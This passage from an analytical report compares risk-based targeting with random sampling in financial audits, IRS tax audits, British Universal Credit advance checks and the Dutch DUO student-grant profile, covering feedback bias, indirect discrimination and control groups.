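| $166,667 or more | 100% | $1 |

The effect is greatest when a few invoices make up much of the balance. Suppose the $10 million consists of ten invoices for $400,000 and 6,000 for $1,000. The ten large invoices contain about 24 of the selected dollars, and the other 36 fall in 36 different small invoices. The auditor therefore examines 46 invoices, including all ten large ones. If the auditor had drawn 46 of the 6,010 invoices with equal probability, the chance of getting none of the large ones would have been 93%.

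Monetary-unit sampling thus combines a focus on stakes with a random sample. The auditor examines every invoice above the interval, as in targeted review, but each smaller invoice has a known chance of selection, so the results apply to the whole balance. If a $10,000 invoice in the sample is $2,500 too high, the auditor divides the error by the invoice's 6% inclusion probability and projects an error of about $41,667. The same $2,500 error in a $400,000 invoice adds only $2,500, because that invoice was certain to be selected and so doesn't represent any others.

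However, if one of the smaller invoices in the sample of 60 is entirely fictitious, the auditor needs more evidence before accepting the balance. The best estimate of the overstatement is one interval, or $166,667, well below the tolerable $500,000, but the upper 95% limit rises from 3 intervals to about 4.74, or $790,000.

Auditors can use smaller samples when they have other evidence about an account. An appendix to *AS 2315* expresses this as

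TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

Here AR is the risk the auditor accepts of missing an error as large as the tolerable misstatement. IR is the risk that such an error arises, CR is the risk that the company's controls fail to catch it, and AP is the risk that the auditor's other tests also miss it. TD is the highest acceptable risk that the sample misses it too. With AR at 5%, IR at 100%, CR at 50% and AP at 30%, TD is 33%. The confidence factor falls from 3 to 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 0.33 is about −1.1), and the sample shrinks from 60 sampled dollars to 22.

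Those percentages are the auditor's judgements, and the PCAOB does not present the model as a complete formula. Multiplying them assumes that the controls and the other tests fail independently. If a finance director can override the controls and also supplies the figures for the other tests, one fraud could get past both, and 22 would be too few.

Using recorded amounts to set the chances of selection can also miss sales that were understated or never recorded. If a clerk records a $200,000 sale as $1,000, it has only a 0.6% chance of being selected, and a sale that nobody recorded can't be selected at all. Auditors need a different list to find missing entries. The PCAOB suggests sampling shipping documents to find unrecorded sales, and payments made after year-end to find bills the company left out.

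### When software tests every transaction

Software can now compare every invoice in an account with the matching shipping record. *AS 1105* treats this as testing all items, if auditors can automate the test effectively. But people usually examine only the transactions that the software flags, so their review is still targeted. In the PCAOB's examples, auditors might look for sales above a certain amount, transactions that particular people processed, or invoices whose dates don't match the shipping dates.

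Such a test may flag hundreds of transactions. The IAASB's *Audit Evidence* (2019) noted that new tools could cover more of a company's transactions but leave auditors with many more items to investigate. When the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, consulted on its 2024 amendments, several respondents asked whether auditors had to examine every flagged item or could take a sample. The PCAOB set no fixed rule and lets auditors decide how to investigate, as long as they obtain enough evidence for the purpose of the test. They should determine whether the flagged items, individually or together, indicate errors in the accounts or weaknesses in the company's controls.

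Auditors can sometimes investigate flagged items as a group. In one of the regulator's examples, customers' payments differ from their invoices because exchange rates moved. If the contracts allow for this and the company accounted for it correctly, the auditor may be able to test that explanation for all the differences together. Grouping may not be appropriate if the items have nothing in common. An auditor could also examine a random 60 of 400 flagged items. If all 60 were correct, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 5%, but only for the flagged items.

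An unflagged transaction has passed one test, which may not detect every kind of error. If an employee invents a sale and creates both an invoice and a shipping record for it, the two will match. This resembles a shared error, in which two systems agree because they make the same mistake. *AS 2315* notes that an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material error. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts recorded in the accounts won't reveal unrecorded ones.

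Some respondents asked whether a test of the whole population that flagged nothing would be sufficient evidence by itself. The PCAOB replied that this depends on the circumstances, and that even when the quantities on all invoices match the shipping records, the auditor may also need to examine a sample of information from outside the company, such as customers' purchase orders and cash receipts. Using software to compare every invoice with the shipping records removes sampling error from that comparison, but the sample of outside information can reveal false sales for which the invoices and shipping records agree.

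Outside documents usually reach the auditor through the company, which could have altered them. The amendments therefore require auditors to find out where such electronic information came from and how the company handled it. Auditors must also test the information for changes or test the controls that protect it. The regulator's inspectors had already found audits that broke the existing rules on evaluating company data and following up flagged items.

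The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for companies that use the calendar year, the 2026 audit is the first under the new rules. They don't specifically address artificial intelligence, which some firms are now testing for much more of the work. Umesh (2026) reports in *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* that KPMG has completed its first AI-driven audit, running it alongside a conventional audit of the same company. Doing both lets a firm investigate where the findings differ, which is a form of disagreement review.

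### The proposed international standards

The international rules are also changing, but more slowly. In August 2026 the IAASB published draft revisions of ISA 500, ISA 330 on responding to risks and ISA 520 on analytical procedures, but not of ISA 530. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) is open for comment until 15 December and favours general principles over rules for particular technologies. The IAASB (2026) work plan sets a target of late 2027 for the final standards. Auditors would start using them about 18 months after approval, so the current ISA 500 is likely to apply until about the middle of 2029.

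The AUASB, Australia's audit standard-setter, summarises the drafts in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Auditors now only have to consider whether information is relevant and reliable. Under the drafts, they would have to evaluate this and obtain evidence that the information is reliable, for example by testing controls. A new appendix explains how these duties apply when auditors use technological tools.

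The draft of ISA 520 covers tests in which an auditor predicts a figure, such as a year's rental income, and compares it with the accounts. The auditor would set a threshold in advance and would have to investigate any difference above it. The threshold could not exceed performance materiality, an amount that auditors set below the level of a material error to leave room for errors they haven't found.

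Auditors currently have to test the amounts in every material category of transactions, however low they judge the risk to be. The draft of ISA 330 would let them skip these tests in some categories where they had identified no risk of a material error. To balance this, the IAASB would strengthen the requirements to document the work and to evaluate whether the evidence is sufficient overall. The change would let auditors spend more time where they expect problems, but if they wrongly judged a category to be safe, they would have fewer results that could reveal the mistake. US standards still require auditors to test the amounts in every significant account.

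## Tax audits: risk scores beside random research audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) receives about 160 million individual tax returns a year and audits about one in 300. It chooses most of these audits to recover unpaid tax. It also audits a few thousand returns chosen largely at random, to find out how much tax people fail to pay.

### Operational and research audits

Operational audits, which aim to recover tax, are a form of targeted review. The best-known tool for choosing them is the Discriminant Function (DIF), a formula the IRS introduced in 1969. It scores each return for audit potential, and the IRS screens the highest-scoring returns first. Many operational audits start in other ways. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), puts DIF's share at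 about 29% of the field audits that the small-business division closed in fiscal 2023.

The National Research Program (NRP) uses a stratified random sample. The IRS sorts returns into groups by income, self-employment and tax credits, then draws some at random from each group. It knows each return's chance of being selected, so it can weight the results to represent all taxpayers. Examiners check nearly every line of these returns, whereas operational audits concentrate on particular issues. Henderson and colleagues explain that the IRS trains DIF on research audits alone. The IRS also uses these audits to estimate under-reporting by individuals, the largest part of the tax gap, which is the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time.

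The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) shows how far the research sample has shrunk, which the IRS attributes to declining resources:

| Tax year | Research audits (approximate) | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | Traditional random sample |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500–14,200 a year | Traditional random sample |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Only cases needed to estimate improper payments |
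| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year | Traditional random sample |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half traditional, half with AI models |
| 2020 | 1,500 | AI models |
| 2021 | 4,000 | AI models |

The IRS expected to keep the sample at 4,000 audits, or about one return in 40,000. Cutting the sample from 14,200 audits to 4,000 would make the margin of error 1.9 times as wide if nothing else about the design changed. Estimates for smaller groups lose more precision. The sample used to include over 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for people with low earnings, and now includes fewer than 500.

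Operational audits are far more common than research audits, and their frequency varies with income. The *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* gives audit rates for 2021 returns, the most recent year for which the usual time limit on audits has passed. The IRS audited 6.6% of people with incomes of $10 million or more, 0.2% of those with incomes between $25,000 and $500,000, and 0.7% of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit. In fiscal 2025 it closed 497,621 audits of all kinds, four-fifths of them by mail.

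### The feedback problem

Suppose the IRS trained a risk score only on audits that the score had selected. If the score rated restaurant owners too high, audits would find few errors among them, and the next version would rate them lower. If it rated landlords too low, nobody would audit them, and the next version's training data would contain no evidence of the mistake. Retraining on these audits can correct the score's false alarms but not the errors it misses, and auditing ten times as many restaurant owners wouldn't reveal errors among landlords. The same problem can arise when an agency uses a score to choose which benefit claims to check.

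Research audits avoid this because any landlord can be selected, whatever their score. But the audits take up the time of many people who paid the right tax. In Henderson and colleagues' data, 53% of randomly chosen audits found less than $200 of extra tax.

In their experiment, however, auditing the returns with the highest predictions still recovered the most money, even though the model learned mainly from audits it had selected. The researchers suggest that the predictions were imperfect enough, and the returns varied enough from year to year, that this method kept selecting different kinds of return. The model also had unusually good data, because its first two years of audits were random and the returns available each year were a stratified random sample. The researchers warn that a larger population and budget might require deliberate exploration.

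### Seeking revenue with known probabilities

Henderson and colleagues wanted one set of audits to recover tax and measure under-reporting, a task they call "optimize-and-estimate". Their method, adaptive bin sampling, works as follows:

1. Train a model on earlier audits to predict the under-reported tax, r, on each return. They used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 500 pieces of information about each return.
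2. Audit a small number of the returns with the highest predictions for certain, if desired.
3. Convert the other predictions into scores between 0 and 1, for example with the formula s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(r − κ))). If there is money for K audits, κ is the Kth-highest prediction. The setting α controls how strongly the method favours high predictions. When it is close to zero, all returns score about the same.
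4. Group returns with similar scores into bins. Each bin must contain at least as many returns as there are audits left to assign, so that it can't run out.
5. Give each bin a probability equal to its average score divided by the sum of all the bins' average scores.
6. For each audit, draw a bin using these probabilities, then draw a return from that bin at random.
7. Divide each result by the return's inclusion probability to estimate total under-reporting. Add the results to the training data and repeat the process the next year.

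Suppose the IRS can audit 40 of 1,000 returns, and the method sorts them into three bins:

| Bin | Returns | Average score | Expected audits | Inclusion probability | $1,000 found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.5% | $200,000 |
| Middle | 150 | 0.3 | 12 | 8% | $12,500 |
| High | 50 | 0.6 | 24 | 48% | $2,083 |

The high-risk bin contains 5% of the returns but receives 60% of the audits. Every return in the low-risk bin still has a chance of being audited, so the estimate is unbiased. Setting a minimum audit probability for each bin makes the estimate less variable but brings in somewhat less revenue.

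They tested the method in their replay of random audits from 2006 to 2014, choosing the 600 audits each year from more than 10,000 returns. Real audits take time, so the choices for 2008 could use results from 2006 but not 2007. Each run used a different random subset of the data.

| Method | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
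| Random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with 10% random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Adaptive bins recovered 5% to 7% less than auditing the returns with the highest predictions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their estimates had almost no bias, but they varied widely from run to run, and a tax authority gets only one run. Combining bias and variation (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives a typical error of about 25% for the steadier version of adaptive bins, 19% for the highest predictions and 15% for the random sample. The mixture with 10% random audits had the lowest error, about 10%. It used a model to estimate under-reporting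 for all returns, including those nobody had audited.

Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider such model-based estimates unacceptable for many public purposes, because nothing guarantees that their bias will be small. At 600 audits a year, an agency that cared only about typical error would still have had good reason to choose the mixture. With 16 times as many audits, the error of adaptive bins would fall from 25% to roughly 6%, while a model's bias might remain.

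The methods that recovered more tax selected more people with incomes above $1 million, and more people whose total income was below $200,000 but who reported over $200,000 on their business or farm forms. They also selected fewer compliant taxpayers. A method that gave extra priority to returns with uncertain predictions selected people with still higher incomes, but it recovered no more tax than selecting the returns with the highest predictions. The experiment counted all audits equally, although complicated returns take examiners longer.

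### Research samples chosen with AI

Since tax year 2019, the IRS has used models in its research audits to predict the risk of an error on each return and the likely change in tax. It draws two samples. For the first, of 1,500 returns, it groups returns by how much they could reveal about types of error that are new or that recent research audits have not covered. It selects at random from each group, so every return has a chance of being chosen. For the second, usually of 2,500, it picks from the remaining returns those more likely to have a large tax change.

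The first sample protects against the feedback problem, but it is only about a tenth the size of the samples before 2016. The second can add to an unbiased estimate only if the IRS knows how likely each return was to be selected. The agency is also exploring ways to combine research audits with operational ones. That would add many results, but the estimate would depend on correctly modelling how the IRS chose the operational audits.

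GAO criticised the IRS for replacing the traditional sample before evaluating the new one. For 2019 the IRS drew 4,000 returns by each process, which allowed a direct comparison, but it dropped the old process before the results were complete. It had no written plan for the evaluation and no targets for the new samples. Some technical documents were drafts or contradicted each other, and none contained everything an analyst would need to run the models. IRS officials called the project a pilot, although they had already decided to continue it.

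According to GAO, the IRS had completed three of GAO's six recommendations by August 2025, all three of them about documentation. The IRS had also written an evaluation plan, but the plan still lacked part of the method. Work on a process for validating updated models was on hold because of competing priorities.

### Reusing the results of operational audits

TIGTA examined the AI models that the IRS uses for operational audits. The models are trained on the current year's returns instead of past audit results. One model for individual returns, for example, predicts each line from the rest of the return and flags large differences from the reported figures as risks. It recommends three issues to the examiner, who can ignore them or add others. Because it is trained on all returns, the model doesn't depend on earlier choices of whom to audit. But an unusual deduction may be legal, and without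 audit results the model can't learn which unusual figures are errors.

The inspector general recommended using those results to improve the models. If an issue rarely leads to a change in tax, the IRS could stop recommending it. If examiners often find errors that the model didn't flag, the IRS could adjust the model to detect them. Those errors would show some of what the model misses, but only on returns the agency had already selected. For large partnerships, the IRS was also reviewing a sample of returns that its model had rated as having no risk, which can reveal errors the model misses entirely.

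TIGTA also found that the IRS had no adequate way to tell whether the models worked better than the methods they replaced. The IRS had tested the individual-return models in pilots with random samples and controls, but it had no process for checking how models performed after deployment. In one pilot, an individual-return model produced more tax per hour of audit work but also more audits that led to no change in the return, and the IRS had not decided whether to use it. The IRS agreed to monitor its models as staffing allowed.

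Staffing has since become a larger obstacle. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 AI projects at the IRS in June 2025, up from ten in 2022. Of the 43 that dealt with tax compliance and fraud, 18 were in operation. Most of the compliance projects give a score or recommendation, and an official decides whether to pursue the case. The research division had lost 63 employees who worked on AI, about a tenth of its staff, and the team overseeing AI governance had lost more than three-quarters of its people. One official told GAO that the IRS might not deploy a model for ranking audits because it might have no one left to do the audits.

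The IRS's examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in fiscal 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to TIGTA figures reported by CFO Brew. New audits of individuals fell by 30% in fiscal 2025. IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits could leave them without enough data to retrain their models, for instance after a change in tax law.

### Errors that examiners miss

Auditing a random sample avoids bias in which returns are chosen, but it doesn't correct for what examiners overlook. The IRS tries to account for this with detection controlled estimation, which compares the results of different examiners and estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found.

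Suppose two examiners each audit 20 similar landlords, and one finds an average of $1,000 in unreported income while the other finds $2,000. If the landlords are alike, the first examiner probably missed something, and the method raises the first examiner's results towards the second's. The IRS does this for each type of income or deduction, controlling for other differences between the returns. It generally needs each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with that item.

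For tax years 2014 to 2016, the adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost each year through individual under-reporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. If the higher figure is right, examiners found about 52% of the missing tax, even though research audits are unusually thorough. For sole proprietors, the adjustment raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion, which would mean examiners found just over 40%.

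Neither total is known to be correct. The method assumes that the examiner who finds more is right. If that examiner had rejected legitimate expenses, the adjustment would spread the mistake to other audits. The adjustment also can't detect an offshore account that every examiner misses. GAO describes a pilot in which specialists in wealthy taxpayers and the examiners who carry out research audits independently reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million. The two groups generally identified different issues, so research audits probably miss some of what the specialists would find.

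Missed errors also affect risk scores, because a score trained on audit results learns to find the errors that examiners recognise. If examiners rarely uncover income hidden in partnerships, the score may rate returns with such income as safe, even if the training audits were chosen at random.

The IRS says it can't test the adjustment by auditing the same taxpayer twice. Smaller samples also make it harder for each examiner to reach 15 comparable audits. The agency was developing a new method for a report due in summer 2026. Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the agency's autumn 2025 tax gap update was late. The latest projection, a tax gap of $696 billion for 2022, still relies on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016.

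### Racial disparity in audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency doesn't ask taxpayers their race or use it to select audits. The figure is a range because the researchers had to estimate race from names and places. They had access to 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly from 2014, according to the Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*.

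Audit rates alone can't show whether one group is audited more because it makes more errors. Suppose the IRS audits 3% of one group and 1% of another, and finds errors in 80% of the audits in each. The 80% covers only people the risk score selected, so either group could have more errors overall. Research audits select people from both groups at random, and their weighted results can show how much tax each group under-reports, as far as examiners can detect it. Researchers can also use these audits to simulate a different score, because they include results for people the current score would pass over.

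Elzayn and colleagues trace much of the disparity among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit to the IRS's choice to prioritize overclaimed refundable credits over other kinds of under-reporting. The IRS pays out refundable credits even to people who owe no tax. Claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit filed 20% of individual returns for 2021 but received 44% of the audits, according to the IRS figures.

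The way the IRS judges its audits can reinforce this choice. GAO found that the IRS judged one system for selecting these audits mainly by the share of audits that led to no change. By that measure, finding a $300 error counts the same as finding a $30,000 one. Some of the system's risk scores also differed by sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001. The agency was testing a new score that it judged by the revenue the audits recovered.

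The study also considered a score that targets total under-reported tax while keeping the number of audited credit claimants the same. Using this score would reduce the share of audited taxpayers who are Black and uncover more unpaid tax. Examiners would spend more time on business income and less on whether a child qualifies as a dependant. Each audit would cost more, however, so the IRS could do fewer on a fixed budget, and the gain in tax would be smaller than if the number of audits stayed the same.

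## Benefit and student-grant checks in Britain and the Netherlands

Governments that pay benefits also have to choose whom to check, and wrongly suspecting someone can delay money they need. In Britain, a model that flags suspicious benefit payments runs alongside a random control group. The Dutch student-finance agency used a risk profile for 11 years, compared it with random samples only occasionally, and did not test it for indirect discrimination.

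### How the British model refers a request

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for those on low incomes or out of work, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025. Since May 2022 it has used a machine-learning model to flag requests that may be fraudulent, according to the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits UK government spending.

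DWP's official record of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes how requests are selected for staff review. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past requests. The model uses details of the claim to estimate the probability that a new request is fraudulent. Requests it rates as high risk go to an employee, who looks at the available information and approves or declines them. DWP usually pays requests on the same day if no fraud control has flagged them. Flagged requests that staff approve typically take one day longer.

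### Flagged and control cases in one queue

Staff also receive control cases, which include randomly chosen requests that the model rated as low-risk. DWP doesn't give staff the risk ratings or tell them that a referral came from the model. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment with the same title as the record, explains that DWP includes low-risk requests to guard against confirmation bias and to monitor the fraud that the model misses.

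Confirmation bias could make a useless model look good. Suppose 10% of flagged requests and 10% of control requests are fraudulent, so the model does no better than chance. If staff knew which requests were flagged, they might examine those more closely and recognise 80% of the frauds among them, but only 40% among the controls. They would then confirm fraud in 8% of flagged requests and 4% of controls, and the model would appear twice as effective as random selection. Staff who expected fraud might also wrongly refuse more requests.

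Mixing the cases prevents this only if staff can't guess which are which. If controls were very rare, staff could safely assume that nearly every referral was suspicious. DWP does not publish the numbers.

Hiding the flag also can't remove a bias that staff and the model share. If staff used to refuse honest requests with some unusual feature, the model may have learned to flag that feature, and staff may still refuse those requests. DWP would count each refusal as a success for the model.

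### What "three times as effective" means

DWP divides the share of flagged requests that staff found to be fraudulent by the share in its control sample. The result for 2024–25 was 2.9, which DWP describes as "around 3 times more effective".

According to DWP, the control sample combines random low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". This can't mean that DWP took the same number of each and simply counted the frauds. If staff find fraud in a share h of high-risk requests and a share l of low-risk ones, the rate in such a sample would be (h + l)/2. The ratio would be

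h ÷ (h + l)/2 = 2h / (h + l)

which can't be more than 2, apart from chance variation. DWP presumably either sampled the same fraction of each group or weighted the results. The control rate would then be an estimate for all requests, and the model would find 2.9 times as many frauds as the same number of random checks.

This is good evidence that the model does better than chance, but the ratio alone doesn't show how often a flag is right. The ratio would be 2.9 if staff confirmed fraud in 29% of flagged requests and 10% of controls, but also if they confirmed it in 2.9% of flagged requests and 1% of controls. In the second case, about 97 of every 100 flagged requests would be acceptable. DWP has not published the rate for either group.

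The ratio also doesn't give the model's recall, the share of all fraud that it finds. Recall is the share of requests flagged multiplied by 2.9, so the model would find 14.5% of the fraud that staff could recognise if it flagged 5% of requests, and 2.9% if it flagged 1%. DWP withholds the scale on which it uses the model.

Missed fraud doesn't distort the ratio if staff miss the same share of it in both groups, because both rates fall by the same proportion. But the ratio compares the model only with random selection, which a simple rule might also beat. DWP credits the model with helping to more than halve the estimated scale of advances fraud, but other controls were operating too. The NAO reports that the model has saved an estimated £4.4 million since May 2022.

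### Older claimants and non-UK nationals

DWP's assessment compared groups by how often the model referred people and how often staff then refused the advance. In the table, 1 means the same rate as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Rate of referral | Rate at which staff refused referred requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
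| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but staff were much less likely to confirm the suspicions about the 55 to 65 group. The figure of 49 for the oldest group, people over 65, is less reliable because they can claim Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances and made up 0.1% of the data.

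The result for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. Staff confirmed about the same share of referrals for them as for UK nationals. A model that applied one risk threshold to everybody could produce this pattern if a larger share of the requests made in non-UK nationals' names were fraudulent. DWP points out that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so those requests may not come from actual non-UK nationals. Even so, honest non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as honest UK nationals to face a check. DWP decided that the results for nationality and for older claimants justified retraining the model.

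It was satisfied with the results for couples, because both figures were below 1. This seems too generous. When the model referred a couple's request, staff were only about a quarter as likely to refuse it as a single claimant's, which suggests that the model was wrong about couples unusually often. The control cases could help settle this by showing how common fraud is in each group as a whole, but DWP has not published them by group.

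There are no results for many groups. Claimants can skip the questions on characteristics such as ethnicity and religion. DWP analyses the answers only if at least 70% of people give them, and too few of the flagged claimants did. Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law for which DWP considered its data good enough.

DWP promised to analyse the model again after retraining. Its official record, published in December 2025, still relied on the 2024–25 results and did not report that retraining had taken place.

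### The Dutch risk profile

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant, and some claim it while still living at home. The difference is about €2,000 a year, according to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. From 2012 to 2023, the student-finance agency DUO used a risk profile to decide which students to investigate.

The profile was a fixed formula based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("Preventing bias"), an audit that DUO commissioned from a Dutch foundation, gives the formula as

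risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1 for universities of applied sciences and 0.8 for research universities. R2 depended on age and distance, and was generally higher for young students who lived near their parents. R3 was an adjustment based on the student's recorded ages and how long the student had lived away. If R2 and R3 added up to 70, a student at the lowest vocational levels would score 84, which DUO classed as very high risk, while a student at a research university would score 56, which was average.

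DUO staff then went through the students in each region, generally starting with the highest scores, and chose whom to visit. They excluded some students, such as couples and those in student houses. Their instructions told them to look for certain living arrangements, including an address near the student's parents, so distance counted both in the risk score and in the staff's selection. In 2014, students in the same postcode as their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average but were 8.3 times as likely to be selected for a visit. Staff could also see students' names.

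PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), an investigation for the education ministry, found that nobody could reproduce how DUO had selected students for visits. It found no documents evaluating the process, and DUO's annual reports to the ministry were mainly about money.

In 2023, journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whose lawyers had fought DUO's accusations had a migration background. Students with lawyers weren't a random sample of those DUO had checked. Statistics Netherlands later supplied figures on the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients, without identifying individuals. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these figures to compare students with a non-European migration background with students of Dutch origin. In 2014, the profile was 2.0 times as likely to rate students with a non-European migration background as high-risk,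 and staff were 6.2 times as likely to select them for a visit. Among students the profile had rated as low-risk, staff were 1.8 times as likely to select those with a non-European migration background.

DUO had not used students' origins in the profile, but its factors were related to them. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (2025), Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues audited the profile using data on 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. For 2014, they used software to sort students into clusters by education, age and distance, without data on origin. The profile rated 50% of one cluster as high-risk, compared with 3% and 19% of the other two. They estimated that 41% of students in the first cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others. An agency that lacks data on ethnicity could use this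 method to find groups to examine more closely, although the clusters alone wouldn't establish discrimination.

The Dutch government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation. It accepted, in an answer to parliament published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2024), that type of education had not been a justified criterion.

### How extra checks make a group look guilty

Suppose two groups each have 10,000 students, and 4% of each group misuse the grant. An agency checks 100 students in one group and 620 in the other. It will find about four cases in the first group and 25 in the second, so 86% of the students it catches will come from the second group, even though misuse is equally common in both. If the agency treats this as evidence that the second group is riskier and checks it even more, the gap will grow. Research audits help tax authorities avoid this kind of feedback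 problem.

DWP's figures show a similar effect. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate of the comparison group, but staff refused a smaller share of those referrals, 0.58 times the comparison group's share. A list of refused advances would therefore make this age group look 62% more fraudulent (2.80 × 0.58 = 1.62), although a check on someone in the group was less likely to find fraud.

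Algorithm Audit concluded that excessive checking largely explained why DUO had found so much misuse among students with a non-European background. These students were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to have a visit that found no misuse. But they were 6.2 times as likely to be selected, so visits seem to have cleared a smaller share of them. Excessive checking may therefore not be the whole explanation, since misuse could have been more common in this group or investigators could have judged these students more harshly.

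The evidence from the visits can't settle this. DUO only had to show that misuse was probable, sometimes based on vague conversations with neighbours, and students then had to disprove it. Students won about a quarter of the court cases, according to Cursor.

### What DUO's random samples could have revealed

DUO did have random samples. The government's internal audit service drew one in 2010, and DUO worked with it on two more in 2014 and 2017. They used the samples to estimate how much misuse remained and whether the targeted checks found more of it. The later two also contained a warning about the profile:

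| Random sample | Misuse among students rated high or very high risk | Misuse among all others |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, all types of education | 7 of 49 (14.3%) | 7 of 338 (2.1%) |
| 2017, vocational students only | 2 of 111 (1.8%) | 9 of 182 (4.9%) |

In 2014 the profile distinguished between higher and lower risk, but its treatment of age looked doubtful. One of the 139 students aged 20 or under had misused the grant, compared with 13 of the 248 older students. The following year, the government abolished the grant for new students in higher education. DUO considered changing the profile but kept it.

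By 2017 the students the profile rated as high-risk had a lower rate of misuse than the rest. The difference could be due to chance, but checks found only two cases of misuse among 111 high-risk students, which would have been unlikely if the group's true rate were above about 6%. Yet DUO's targeted checks found misuse in 35% of cases in 2019, which the profile alone can hardly explain. Staff may have been good at choosing students from the list, or investigators may have been more inclined to find misuse in targeted cases. Mixing random cases into the same visits, without telling investigators which were which, would have helped to separate these explanations.

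The samples were too small to compare misuse by origin. The estimates by Holstege and colleagues imply that about 19% of students had a non-European background, or roughly 74 of the 387 in the 2014 sample. At the average misuse rate of 3.5%, only about three of them would have misused the grant. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, to 7%, would have required about 2,500 random checks.

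But comparing the origins of the students DUO checked with those of all grant recipients was enough to show, without a random sample, that it was checking one group far more often than another. Statistics Netherlands eventually made that comparison possible. Cursor reports PwC's finding that people already knew in 2010 that staff mainly selected vocational students with "a non-Dutch-sounding last name". After a scandal over false fraud accusations against parents claiming childcare benefit, DUO examined whether its profile discriminated directly, but apparently did not consider whether neutral factors could have the same effect.

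### The cost of random checks

DUO stopped using the profile in 2023 and began choosing students at random. This gives students an equal chance of selection, apart from vulnerable groups such as those in care institutions, whom DUO still excludes from visits. It also means checking many more innocent people for each case of misuse:

| Checks | Students checked | Misuse found | Students cleared per case found |
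|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, 2014 | 3,179 | 1,238 (38.9%) | 1.3 |
| Random, 2014 | 387 | 14 (3.6%) | 27 |
| Random, 2017 | 293 | 11 (3.8%) | 26 |
| Targeted, 2019 | 934 | 330 (35.3%) | 1.2 |

The targeted checks also included 375 cases in 2014 and 198 in 2019 with no clear result, for example because the student wasn't at home.

DUO would have had to check about 34,000 students at random to find 1,238 cases, and about 33,000 of them would have done nothing wrong, compared with 1,566 under the targeted system. If it had chosen its 3,179 checks at random, it would have found about 115 cases. Targeting still found only about 14% of the estimated misuse. The 2014 sample implies that about 9,000 of the 248,649 recipients were misusing the grant (the 95% range is roughly 5,000 to 15,000).

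Algorithm Audit advised DUO to draw a larger random sample and justify each factor before using a risk profile again, and to avoid counting the same factor at two stages. It also suggested hiding names from the staff who select students for checks.

DUO could have kept a permanent control group and still found many more cases than by checking only at random. If 400 of its 3,179 checks in 2014 had been random, it would have found about 140 (11%) fewer cases. At 400 a year, it would have reached 2,500 random checks in a little over six years.

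## Content moderation: reviewing the most harmful posts first

Posts on a social network usually appear immediately, whereas a benefits agency can hold a payment until someone has checked the claim. A harmful post can keep doing damage while it waits for review, so Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has to decide which posts its moderators review first as well as how many they review.

### Severity, spread and likelihood

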